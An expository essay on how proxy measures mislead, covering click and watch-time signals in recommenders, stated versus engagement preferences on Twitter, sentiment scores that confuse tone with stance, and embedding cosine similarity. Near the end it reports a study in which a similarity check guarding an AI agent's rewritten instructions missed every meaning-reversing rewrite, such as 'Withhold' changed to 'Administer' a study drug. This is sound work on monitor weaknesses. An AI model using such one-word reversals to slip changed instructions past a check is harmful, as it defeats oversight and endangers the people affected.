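Watch time still adds information that clicks don't give, because people can stop watching a video that disappoints them. In *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the three suggestions that the Norwegian streaming service TV 2 shows when a film or series ends. One used each viewer's general tastes, and the other relied mainly on what people tend to watch after the title that had just finished. They collected data for ten days in May 2024, with about 100,000 impressions a day.

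People clicked 1.73% of the suggestions based on general tastes and 1.65% of the others. But they watched at least half of the video after 24.2% of clicks in the first group and 26.7% in the second. An engineer would choose the first system when comparing clicks but the second when comparing viewing.

The viewing figures are shares of clicks, so they have the same weakness as a click-through rate. A system could raise them by attracting only a few very keen viewers. Multiplying the two rates avoids this, and gives about 419 half-watched videos per 100,000 impressions for the first system and about 440 for the second, which is still ahead but by only 5%. A rough calculation from the number of impressions suggests that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

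Zou and colleagues studied why people open things they turn out not to want. They distinguish *hesitation*, when someone is unsure and needs more information, from *tolerance*, when someone continues with an item but ends up uninterested. They surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers and received 5,556 valid responses to one survey and 2,879 to another. In the first survey, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them.

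These answers show that the experience is familiar, at least among developers, but they are weaker evidence for how to label a click. For instance, 90% agreed that viewing a product without buying or saving it implies a lack of real interest. The question suggested that interpretation, and someone comparing products may also leave without buying or saving anything, then buy one a week later.

The researchers then changed how a video service's ranking system learned from clicks. The system had counted every click as a success. After the change, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Other clicks counted as failures in one pair of tests and as weak successes in the other. Each of the four tests lasted seven days and had 80,000 users in the experimental group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by an average of 0.67%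 and 0.36% in the first pair, and 0.15% and 0.58% in the second. Time on the platform fell by between 1.2% and 1.8% in three tests and barely changed in the fourth.

If these results are right, people spent less time on the service and were more likely to return, so total watch time would have been a misleading guide to retention. But the evidence isn't strong, because the daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70% and the paper gives no margins of error for the averages.

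### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Twitter's engagement-based ranking matched what users said they wanted.

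In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological tweets already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm added to that choice.

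The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
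| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological timeline did. Yet people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less. An average over all tweets would have hidden the result for political tweets.

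The study covers one point in time, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many, but Milli and colleagues found similar results when they looked at only the first five tweets in each timeline.

Stated preferences are also a proxy. The survey recorded what people said just after reading a tweet, when they may have been tired of answering questions or wanted to seem less fond of political arguments than they are. Someone may say they want serious news and still be glad to read gossip. The two measures disagree about political tweets, but the results can't show which is closer to what is good for the reader. Finding out would require another measure, such as whether people still think a week later that the time was well spent.

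Stated interests also cannot simply replace a record of behaviour. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared stated interests, recommendations and clicks for users of a news app over six months. The topics people said they wanted only partly matched the topics they clicked, though the match was better than chance. Recommendation lists contained 11.29% of clicked articles, compared with 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the same days' lists. Many clicks came from other parts of the app, so it would have been wrong to treat them as reactions to the recommendations.

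Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side.

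This result complicates the idea that engagement captures impulses while surveys capture considered judgement, because people seem to want to see less from the other side even when asked to reflect. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. Breaking ties between equally scored tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side greatly reduced such hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

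### Inferring value from one signal of known meaning

Surveys reach few users, while platforms record almost everyone's behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore proposed a way to infer value from many kinds of behaviour at once, using one action whose meaning is fairly clear. They call it the *anchor*. They tried the method on three days of Twitter notifications, with the "See less often" button as the anchor.

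Let $V=1$ if a person valued a notification and $A=1$ if they pressed the button. The goal is to estimate $P(V=1)$ given everything the person did. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea:

1. Assume that nobody presses the button on a notification they value, so $P(V=1 \mid A=1)=0$.
2. Assume an overall share of valued notifications. The researchers used 50%.
3. Work out how often people press the button on notifications they don't value. If they press it on 2% of all notifications, and half have no value to them, the rate is $0.02/0.5=4\%$.
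4. Look at how often the button press goes with some other behaviour, $X$. If people press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then $0.4/4=10\%$ of those had no value, so a reply implies a 90% chance of value. If they press it on 1.6% of those whose video they watch, watching implies a 60% chance.

In symbols, the last step is

$$P(V=0 \mid X=1)=\frac{P(A=1 \mid X=1)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0)}.$$

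This works only if, among notifications that people don't value, $X$ doesn't change the chance that they press the button. Opening a notification probably does, because people often need to read a tweet before they can reject it. If they pressed the button on 5% of opened notifications, the formula would imply that 125% of them had no value. In practice, when the researchers treated all behaviours as independent once value was known, most of the estimated probabilities were negative.

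The full method solves this with a diagram of which behaviours can affect which others. It assumes that pressing the anchor depends on value whatever else the person did, and that pressing it does not cause any of the other recorded behaviours. It also assumes that once someone has pressed the anchor, knowing whether they opened the notification first does not change the estimate of the notification's value.

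The method then handles opened and unopened notifications separately, which requires knowing how often people open notifications they value and ones they don't. Logs don't record these rates, so the researchers estimated them from two older sets of notifications, one sent at random and one chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people opened 2% of the random set and 6% of the chosen set, the opening rate would be 2% for unvalued notifications and $2\times 6\%-2\%=10\%$ for valued ones. If people had instead valued 10% of the random set, the rates would be 1% and 11%.

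With these inputs, the estimated chance that someone valued a notification was 65% if they clicked it, 77% if they watched its video and 93% if they replied. The method also picked up a combination that a fixed number of points per action would miss. For people who spent a long time in the app, the estimate was 91% if they had entered through the notification on their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked it inside the app.

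These percentages depend on an assumption and aren't measured shares of valued notifications. In the simplified example, assuming an overall share of 20% instead of 50% would lower the figure from 90% to 84% for replies and from 60% to 36% for video. The order would stay the same, so the assumption matters less for ranking than for reporting how much people value the service.

The anchor, "See less often", is a bigger concern. Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected the favourite button because people use it for other purposes, but "See less often" may have the same problem. Someone might press it on a good tweet they have already seen, or because they get too many notifications. The random notifications are another weak point. The researchers acknowledge that if the older algorithm had chosen notifications to get clicks, people may have clicked its choices more often without valuing them more.

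They checked the method mainly by asking whether the results looked reasonable, for example whether a reply indicated more value than a click. An earlier version of the diagram failed this check, so they added links from opening and clicking to the button, and the results improved. The links make sense, but the check is much weaker because they used the same expectations to revise the model and to judge it. Comparing the estimates with a survey of the same users, which the paper suggests as a further test, would be more convincing.

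### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried combining surveys with behaviour. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers on a five-point scale in 18 countries. For comparison, they ran two separate surveys, one asking whether the video was worth the person's time and the other whether it matched their interests.

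Before the main survey, the researchers asked eight people to think aloud while answering, to check that they understood the question. The answers correlated with those to the other two questions at 0.63 and 0.58, which suggests that the three questions measure related but different things. They overlapped little with likes, shares and other recorded behaviour.

The main test was whether the answers could predict who came back the next day. A model that used people's past behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer to the new survey question raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference. These results are good evidence that the new question predicts returning, but weaker evidence that it measures value, because people also return out of habit. The worth-your-time question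 may be closer to value even though it predicts returning less well.

Meta couldn't ask everyone about every video, so the researchers trained a model to predict the answer. The ranking system moved a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and down if it was below 38%. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. The paper calls some of these changes percentage points, but a number of sessions can only change by a percentage. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so the evidence is clearer for fewer unwelcome videos than for more visits. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

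The experiment used predicted survey answers rather than actual ones. The prediction model's inputs included expected engagement and past negative feedback, so part of the fall in complaints may have come from using those signals directly. And although people's actual answers overlapped little with their recorded behaviour, the predicted answers were based largely on such behaviour. A company that adopts this approach would need to validate the predictions by continuing to survey a random sample of users and comparing their answers with the predicted ones.

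## Sentiment scores

Platforms also store what people write. A sentiment score summarizes the feeling in a text as a label, such as "positive", or as a number between −1 and 1. Companies use these scores to estimate how customers feel about a product, and political scientists use them to estimate public opinion of a politician. What a score actually measures depends on how it was produced.

### Three ways to make a score

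The simplest method adds up ratings of single words. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built one of the most popular word lists. They collected over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons, and had ten people rate each one out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 entries whose average rating wasn't zero and on which the raters largely agreed. "Great" scores 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

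Five rules then adjust the values for grammar and emphasis. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, "extremely" strengthens the next word by 0.293 on average and "marginally" weakens it by as much, so "extremely good" comes to about 2.19 and "marginally good" to 1.61. The program adds up the values in a text and rescales the total. The literal question is roughly *How pleasant did ten strangers find these words when they saw them one at a time?*

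A trained classifier learns from whole texts or phrases that people have labelled, and predicts the label those annotators would probably have given a new one. Its prediction therefore depends on what the annotators saw and what they were like. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common source of labels, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains 215,154 phrases and sentences from film reviews, each rated from 1 to 25 by at least three online workers. Some are as short as "Like life on an island", which could be praise or a complaint. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* finds that annotators label less accurately when a task doesn't suit their abilities, for instance when it calls for emotional intelligence and they are better at careful reasoning.

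With a prompted language model, the user writes an instruction such as "classify the sentiment of this text", and the model generates a label. The literal question is *Which label does this model produce for this text after this instruction?* This method needs no labelled examples, but a different instruction or model can change the label.

### Tone, stance and lasting opinion

People who use sentiment scores may want to know any of three things. *Emotional tone* is how positive or negative the language is. *Stance* is the position a text takes toward a named target, such as a person or a policy. The writer's *lasting opinion* is what they think of the target in general, even when they aren't writing about it.

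*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary," which is negative in tone but supportive in stance.

Stance also depends on which target the user has in mind. *On the Reliability and Validity of Detecting Approval of Political Actors* (Sen, Flöck and Wagner, 2020) discusses a tweet that called Jeb Bush the only sane candidate among the Republicans. Its tone is positive and it supports Bush, but it opposes Donald Trump, whom it doesn't mention.

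Tone is a fair stand-in for stance in product reviews. A review usually judges one product, so people who like the product mostly write positive things. Tone is a worse stand-in when people write about protests, because protests start from grievances. A supporter may write angrily about whatever caused the protest, and an opponent may write cheerfully about the way things are. Political arguments have the same problem whenever people can support one side by attacking the other.

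### The Women's March tweets

The Women's March of January 2017 was a protest in Washington and hundreds of other places against the incoming Trump administration. *The geography of sentiment towards the Women's March of 2017* (Felmlee, Blanford and colleagues, 2020) used VADER to score tweets from a collection of about 2.45 million. Tweets about the March averaged 0.34 on a scale from −4 to +4, and negative averages were rare outside a few cities with very few tweets. The researchers concluded that the March had considerable online support across the country.

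Bestvater and Monroe, in *Sentiment is Not Stance* (2023), tested the assumption behind this conclusion, that positive tweets support the March and negative ones oppose it. They took a random sample of 20,000 March tweets and had two people label the tone and the stance of each by hand. On a subset that both people labelled, they agreed about tone 88% of the time and about stance 91% of the time. The published counts cover 19,612 tweets:

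| | Positive tone | Negative tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the March | 13,242 | 3,723 | 16,965 |
| Opposes the March | 494 | 2,153 | 2,647 |

About 87% of the tweets supported the March, but only 70% were positive in tone. Although 81% of opposing tweets were negative, compared with 22% of supportive ones, 63% of all negative tweets were supportive because there were more than six supportive tweets for every opposing one. Supporters who wrote negative tweets were, for example, angry about the election or afraid of losing their rights.

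Bestvater and Monroe then used the hand labels to train a stance classifier based on BERT, a language model that researchers can adapt to a task with a modest number of examples. Its F1 score was 0.853 on tweets that were not used in training. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it labels as positive, and 1 is perfect.) When they applied the classifier to the original study's data, they found that Felmlee and colleagues were right that most of the tweets were supportive, but had understated how many by using VADER.

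The error matters more when someone wants to relate support to another variable, such as ideology. Bestvater and Monroe took 1,500 tweets by different people and estimated each person's ideology from the accounts they followed. In the hand-labelled data, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to support the March. VADER's scores showed the same pattern much more weakly, so support looked more evenly spread across the political range than it was.

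### Whether a better sentiment classifier helps

The problem might have been that VADER, a crude tool, measured tone badly. To find out, Bestvater and Monroe compared several methods on two more sets of texts. One had 7,146 survey answers mentioning Trump, from people asked what in American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. The other had 3,660 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018, when he faced an accusation of sexual assault. The table shows F1 scores for recovering tone and stance.

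| Method | Trump, tone | Trump, stance | Kavanaugh, tone | Kavanaugh, stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.754 | 0.514 |
| BERT trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.954 | 0.582 |
| BERT trained on stance | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.576 | 0.938 |

BERT trained on tone recognised tone almost perfectly in the Kavanaugh tweets but did little better than guessing on stance. Both sides were mostly angry, one about the accusation and the other about the delay, and the correlation between tone and stance was only 0.03. The same model recognised stance well when trained on stance labels.

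A better sentiment classifier helped with the Trump answers, where tone and stance had a correlation of 0.51. Part of the gain arose because VADER produced no usable score for half of these answers, and the researchers had it guess at random for those. Without them, VADER's F1 score for stance rose from 0.620 to 0.670. The labels are also indirect. An answer counted as positive if the question was about pride or hope, and as supportive if the person approved of Trump elsewhere in the survey, so "stance" here is closer to a lasting opinion.

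Measuring tone instead of stance can change a study's conclusion. In the Kavanaugh tweets, hand labels for stance showed that conservatives were far more likely than liberals to support the nomination. That relationship disappeared when BERT, trained on tone, scored the tweets. A researcher who relied on the BERT scores would have concluded that Americans of all political views disliked Kavanaugh about equally.

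Tone can be harder to judge than stance. The two people who labelled the Kavanaugh tweets agreed about stance 98% of the time but about tone only 81%. For example, they disagreed about the tone of "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation", though both could see that the writer opposed him.

### Why differences between groups shrink

A little algebra explains the weakened link with ideology. Suppose that a share $p$ of a group supports something. Let the *sensitivity*, $Se$, be the chance that a supporter's text gets a positive score, and the *specificity*, $Sp$, the chance that an opponent's text gets a negative score. Positive scores come from supporters whom the method labels correctly and opponents whom it labels wrongly, so the observed share of positive scores is

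$$p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se+Sp-1).$$

If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the term $1-Sp$ cancels when we subtract one group's share from the other's:

$$\text{observed difference} = (p_1-p_2)(Se+Sp-1).$$

Suppose that 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives support a protest, and that a score has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.70. The observed shares are

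$$0.80\times0.75+0.20\times0.30=66\%$$

$$0.20\times0.75+0.80\times0.30=39\%.$$

The true difference of 60 points shrinks to 27, which is 60 times 0.45. Collecting more texts would make the estimate of 27 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the score is no better than chance and the difference disappears. If they add up to less than 1, the difference changes sign.

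The hand labels show how much of this comes from using tone at all, even when people read the tone themselves. In the March tweets, positive tone as a sign of support had a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.81, so a difference would shrink by about two fifths. In the Kavanaugh tweets, the figures were 0.26 and 0.77, and a true difference of 60 points would shrink to less than 2. (Bestvater and Monroe used logistic regression, where the amount of shrinkage differs, but the reason is the same.)

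All this assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups. If they aren't, the term $1-Sp$ may not cancel, and the observed difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 50% of older people support a protest, but younger supporters write more angrily, so the sensitivity is 0.45 for them and 0.75 for older people. With a specificity of 0.70 for both groups, the observed shares are 39% for younger people and 52.5% for older people, so younger people appear to support the protest much less than older people do, although they support it more. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) warn about such errors in studies that use automatic labels in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, and argue that researchers can correct for them.

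Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, looked for unequal errors in GPT-3.5 and four smaller language models. The models' sensitivity differed only slightly between political tweets in African American English and those in Standard American English, and the models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana. These models are old, and an automatic classifier labeled the tweets' dialects, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the problem in current systems. But small differences can matter when groups have similar views. If half of a group supports something, a sensitivity 5 points lower reduces its measured support by 2.5 points.

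### Asking a language model

When researchers began to use language models for this work, many asked only for the "sentiment" of a text. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, tested how models interpreted the word. He gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B three instructions: one asked for stance toward a politician, one for emotional tone, and one for sentiment without defining it.

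The labels for "sentiment" mostly matched the labels for tone but matched the stance labels much less well. Burnham concluded that a researcher who asked for sentiment but wanted stance would get the right label at most about two thirds of the time. Asking for stance worked far better with the two larger models. Even when he wanted tone, asking for tone worked slightly better than asking for sentiment. All three models are now obsolete, but the word "sentiment" is still ambiguous.

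Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, found that the wording of the instruction mattered most when a text had more than one target. Two people scored 626 tweets by ordinary users for stance toward Joe Biden, Trump or both, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.78 when the instruction asked for stance toward a named candidate. Asking for sentiment gave worse results, above all for the 126 tweets that mentioned both men. This makes sense, because a single sentiment score can't represent both stances in a tweet that praises Biden and attacks Trump. In the tweets that mentioned both, VADER's correlation with stance toward Biden was about −0.1, which is not clearly different from zero.

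Griswold and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few hundred hand-labelled tweets, though the improvement was often too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers need some hand-labelled texts anyway to check a language model's labels.

Messerschmidt and colleagues studied why models and people disagree even about film reviews, where tone should work well as a proxy. They asked GPT-4o to label 150,030 phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive, neutral or negative. It agreed with the human annotators on 83% of the phrases they rated negative, 68% of the neutral ones and 64% of the positive ones. Most disagreements involved the neutral label. The model and the annotators gave opposite labels to only 2,735 phrases (1.8%), and the researchers read 457 of these closely.

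They sorted the causes into context, such as knowledge about other films, and language, such as sarcasm. But several of their examples also seem to reflect a difference between a text's tone and its stance toward the film. GPT-4o labeled "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" positive, while people read it as criticism of the film. It labeled "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" negative, while people read it as praise. GPT-4o had been instructed to give the sentiment of the text without using outside context. The instruction didn't mention judging the text's opinion of a film, so the model and the annotators were probably answering different questions some of the time.

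The researchers sided with GPT-4o over the human annotators in 44% of the 457 cases. They did so 71% of the time when the model's label was positive and the annotators' was negative, but only 18% of the time when it was the other way round. The way they selected phrases may explain part of this gap. The human ratings counted as negative included many close to the cutoff for neutral, whereas those counted as positive were all strongly positive.

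### From texts to people, and from people to the public

Even a perfect stance label describes only one text. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares tweets with their writers' survey answers. The study covers 1,129 Americans and four topics from 2020 and early 2021: Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged each writer's stance, so the comparison shows how well careful human readers can infer people's opinions from their tweets.

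They almost never identified people whose survey answers were neutral. Many people answered the surveys while still undecided and tweeted about the topic after they had decided. The researchers also defined "neutral" broadly, so on vaccines it included people who were "somewhat likely" to get one. Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in a survey. The share would probably be lower among ordinary users, because the researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of people from each side.

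Some of these people had changed their minds, for instance after deciding to get vaccinated. But two surveys of the same person agreed much more often than a survey and a tweet separated by the same length of time, so changes of mind can't fully explain the mismatch. People may avoid expressing some opinions on Twitter, and some tweets are ambiguous. A parent who complained about teaching children at home during a lockdown might still have supported the lockdown.

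The last step is to infer the public's opinion from the opinions of people who post. Sen and colleagues distinguish *measurement errors*, which come from how researchers measure opinion, from *representation errors*, which come from whose opinions they measure. A better stance classifier reduces only measurement errors.

Joseph and colleagues' study shows how few people a collection of tweets can represent. Only 14% of survey respondents gave the researchers a Twitter handle. Of the 15,160 valid handles, 3,323 (22%) had tweeted about Trump and 1,338 (9%) about vaccines. The people who tweeted about Trump did so 146 times each on average, so a simple count of tweets gives the most weight to the people who tweet most. Twitter users were also further to the left than Americans in general.

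The same caution applies to the Women's March. According to the hand labels, 87% of the sampled tweets supported it. This is good evidence about what people posted, but it doesn't show that 87% of Americans supported the March. People who marched had more reason than most to tweet about it that day, and the original study used only tweets with a location attached, a feature that few users turn on.

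## Embedding similarity

An *embedding* is a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) that a model computes from a text. People compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Software uses this comparison to search for passages and filter out duplicates, and researchers use it to measure novelty, creativity and agreement.

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

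$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the cosine is $(12+12)/(5\times 5)=0.96$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

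### How training decides which texts are close

According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), most modern embedding models learn by *contrastive training*. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They then adjust the model so that paired texts get similar vectors and other texts don't. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (2026) gives a common version of the formula. For a text $i$ and its partner $p$, training tries to raise

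$$P(i,p)=\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{\cos(z_i,z_a)/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is a text's vector, the sum covers all the other texts in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.1, the partner's cosine is 0.8, and two other texts have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3. Then $P$ is 88%. Raising the partner's cosine to 0.9 increases it to 95%.

The choice of pairs therefore determines what "close" means. The pairs in the CEFR paper are texts at the same difficulty level for language learners, so a high cosine indicates similar difficulty. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) pairs texts by the same author, so a high cosine indicates shared authorship. A general-purpose model learns from many kinds of pairs, so its cosines reflect a mixture of kinds of similarity.

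A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, so a cutoff that works for one model may fail for another. Adding 0.1 to every cosine multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves $P$ unchanged. This objective therefore rewards differences between cosines, not any particular level.

The literal question is: *How closely do these two vectors point the same way, under a model trained to bring certain pairs of texts together?*

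### Why topic can dominate the score

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, split each vector into a part $c$ for the concept of interest and a part $z$ for nuisance factors such as topic, style and length. If the two parts use separate coordinates, their dot products add up, and so do their squared lengths:

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}.$$

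When both texts have a concept part of length $a$ and a nuisance part of length $b$, this becomes a weighted average:

$$\frac{a^2\cos(c_i,c_j)+b^2\cos(z_i,z_j)}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The weights are squared lengths, so a longer part counts for far more. Suppose the concept is a writer's position on a policy, with length 1, and the nuisance part is the topic, with length 10. The topic then has 99% of the weight. Two texts with opposite positions on the same topic score $(-1+100)/101=0.98$, while two texts with identical positions on unrelated topics score $(1+0)/101=0.01$.

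| | Same topic | Unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Identical concepts | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Opposite concepts | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Within a single topic, the cosine still ranks texts correctly, but all the scores lie between 0.98 and 1. Real texts rarely have exactly the same topic. If the cosine between their topic parts is 0.98 instead of 1, two texts that agree completely get the same score as two that disagree completely about exactly the same topic.

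The lengths of 1 and 10 are invented, and real models don't divide their coordinates so neatly. Training on suitable pairs can make the concept part larger. But a generally better model won't necessarily solve the problem, because a model that captured everything about a text would capture its topic and style too.

### Whether a model can separate the parts by itself

Li and colleagues also argue that unlabelled text alone can't show a model which hidden factor is the concept. The argument has three steps:

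1. Suppose that a concept $c$ and nuisance factors $z$ generate each text. They are independent, and each has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread.
2. Rotate the factors. With one nuisance factor, for example, replace $c$ and $z$ with $h_1=(c+z)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_2=(z-c)/\sqrt{2}$. These are also independent and normal, with the same spread.
3. A process that starts from $h_1$ and $h_2$, rotates them back and then writes the text produces exactly the same texts, equally often.

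The data fit both descriptions equally well, so a model might learn a mixture of novelty and length where a researcher hopes to find only novelty.

The argument is valid, but it shows little about cosine similarity, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them. The argument matters more for someone who wants to use one coordinate as a measure of novelty. The problem with cosine similarity is that it adds up all the factors, and it would do so even if a model had separated them perfectly, as in the table above.

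Most modern embedding models also break the first assumption, because they are trained on pairs of texts. If the texts in each pair share an author but differ in topic, the model learns to disregard topic. This helps only with the property that the paired texts share. Training on questions and answers doesn't teach a model to distinguish novel texts from others, so a researcher who wants to measure novelty still needs some labelled examples or a good reason to think the model's embeddings separate the two.

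Dropping the Gaussian assumption helps only in some cases. If the vectors are weighted sums of independent factors that aren't Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover the factors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses it to find interpretable axes in embeddings and to split the cosine into a sum over them. But *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), on which Li and colleagues based their argument, proves a similar impossibility result for any independent factors if the process that turns them into data can be arbitrarily complicated. A later *Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours the right answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice.

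### Arbitrary scaling in some models

Cosines can also be arbitrary for a reason unrelated to topic. Some recommender systems give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that different sets of vectors can give identical predictions but different cosines.

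In this invented example, each row multiplies the items' first coordinate by some number and divides the user's by the same number:

| Item A | Item B | User | User's predicted interest in A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (6, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three rows make the same predictions, so there is no basis in the data for preferring one. The items look similar, unrelated or opposed depending on which row training happens to produce.

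Whether this happens depends on how training penalises large values. Steck and colleagues studied two common methods for linear models. One penalises only the product of the user and item matrices, so every rescaling that preserves the product is equally good. In an extreme case, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The other method penalises the two matrices separately and gives a single set of cosines, though Steck and colleagues don't know whether these are the best measure of similarity.

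Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity itself. If training forces every vector to have length 1, as contrastive training usually does, rescaling is no longer possible. The proof fails in some cases, such as a system with only the two items above, but these are unlikely with many varied items. Bouhsine agrees that the warning holds for recommender systems trained on dot products, and that setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help.

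This is a good defence of most text embedding models, whose training adjusts the cosine directly. But it shows only that their cosines aren't arbitrary, and a well-defined cosine can still mostly measure topic.

### Similar, related and agreeing

Coffee is similar to tea but only related to mugs. A shop that has run out of coffee should suggest tea, but a model trained on products people buy together may suggest a mug. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) describes a way to check for such mismatches. Experts arrange concepts on a canvas, placing similar ones close together, and researchers compare these distances with the model's.

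Two texts can contradict each other and still have a high cosine, which people also read as a sign of agreement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gave a higher cosine, 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check in an AI agent system that was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The check did so only if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it, and the lowest score among them was 0.83. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness.

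A different cutoff wouldn't have helped much. People often reverse an instruction by changing one word, but use many new words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal had a 72% word overlap with the original, compared with 6% for a complete restatement. (Overlap is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either.) Cosine similarity partly tracks this overlap, so reversals can score higher than restatements.

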